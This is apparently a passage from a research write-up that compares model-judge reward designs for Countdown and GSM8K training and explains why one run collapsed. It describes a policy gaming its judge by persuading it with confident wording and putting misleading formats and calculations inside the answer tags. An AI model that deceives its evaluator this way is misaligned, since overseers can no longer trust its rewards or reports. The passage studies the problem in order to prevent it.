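| What the judge has to do | Evaluate one expression | Decide whether a solution to a word problem is right |
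| What the judge reads | The numbers, the target and the expression | The problem, the full solution and the final answer |
| Instruction | A list of specific checks | "Is the answer correct?" |
| Reward | True or false | Log-probability of "Yes" |
| Outcome | A temporary dip in reward accuracy | Over 90% accuracy, then collapse when training continued far past that point |

The easier check probably helped. The model can judge a Countdown expression using only the rules and some arithmetic, whereas a judge of word problems has to understand the situation and may repeat the policy's misreading. But an easy check isn't enough, because the three prompts that failed in Simonds and colleagues' experiment were also for Countdown.

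The policy also had less room to persuade the judge on Countdown, which read only the expression, than the judge on GSM8K, which read the policy's assurances. Hiding the reasoning is a sensible precaution for any model judge, but it isn't sufficient either. Simonds and colleagues also hid everything outside the answer tags, and their policy still put misleading formats and calculations inside them. The explicit instructions seem to have closed some of these gaps.

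The form of the reward may matter as well. Once the judge replies "true" to every rollout for a puzzle, that puzzle no longer changes the policy. A log-probability reward almost always differs slightly between rollouts, so it keeps changing the policy. On GSM8K, where the policy already solved over 90% of the problems, many of the remaining differences in reward must have come from how convincing a correct solution sounded. Training would then have kept rewarding persuasive wording when the policy had little mathematics left to learn.

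The simplest explanation, that the Countdown runs were too short, is still possible. The GSM8K run also looked healthy at first. If the Countdown runs used He and colleagues' usual 64 questions per step, the dip at step 200 came after about three passes through the puzzles. A second, lasting decline could have followed in a longer run.

Countdown suits this test because a program can measure true accuracy at every step without labels. A trainer could continue the successful run for several times as long, then repeat it with a judge that reads the full solution and answers only "Is the answer correct?" If the original version stays stable and the changed one collapses, the prompt and the hidden reasoning matter more than the puzzle. If both collapse, the puzzle's easy check only delayed the collapse.
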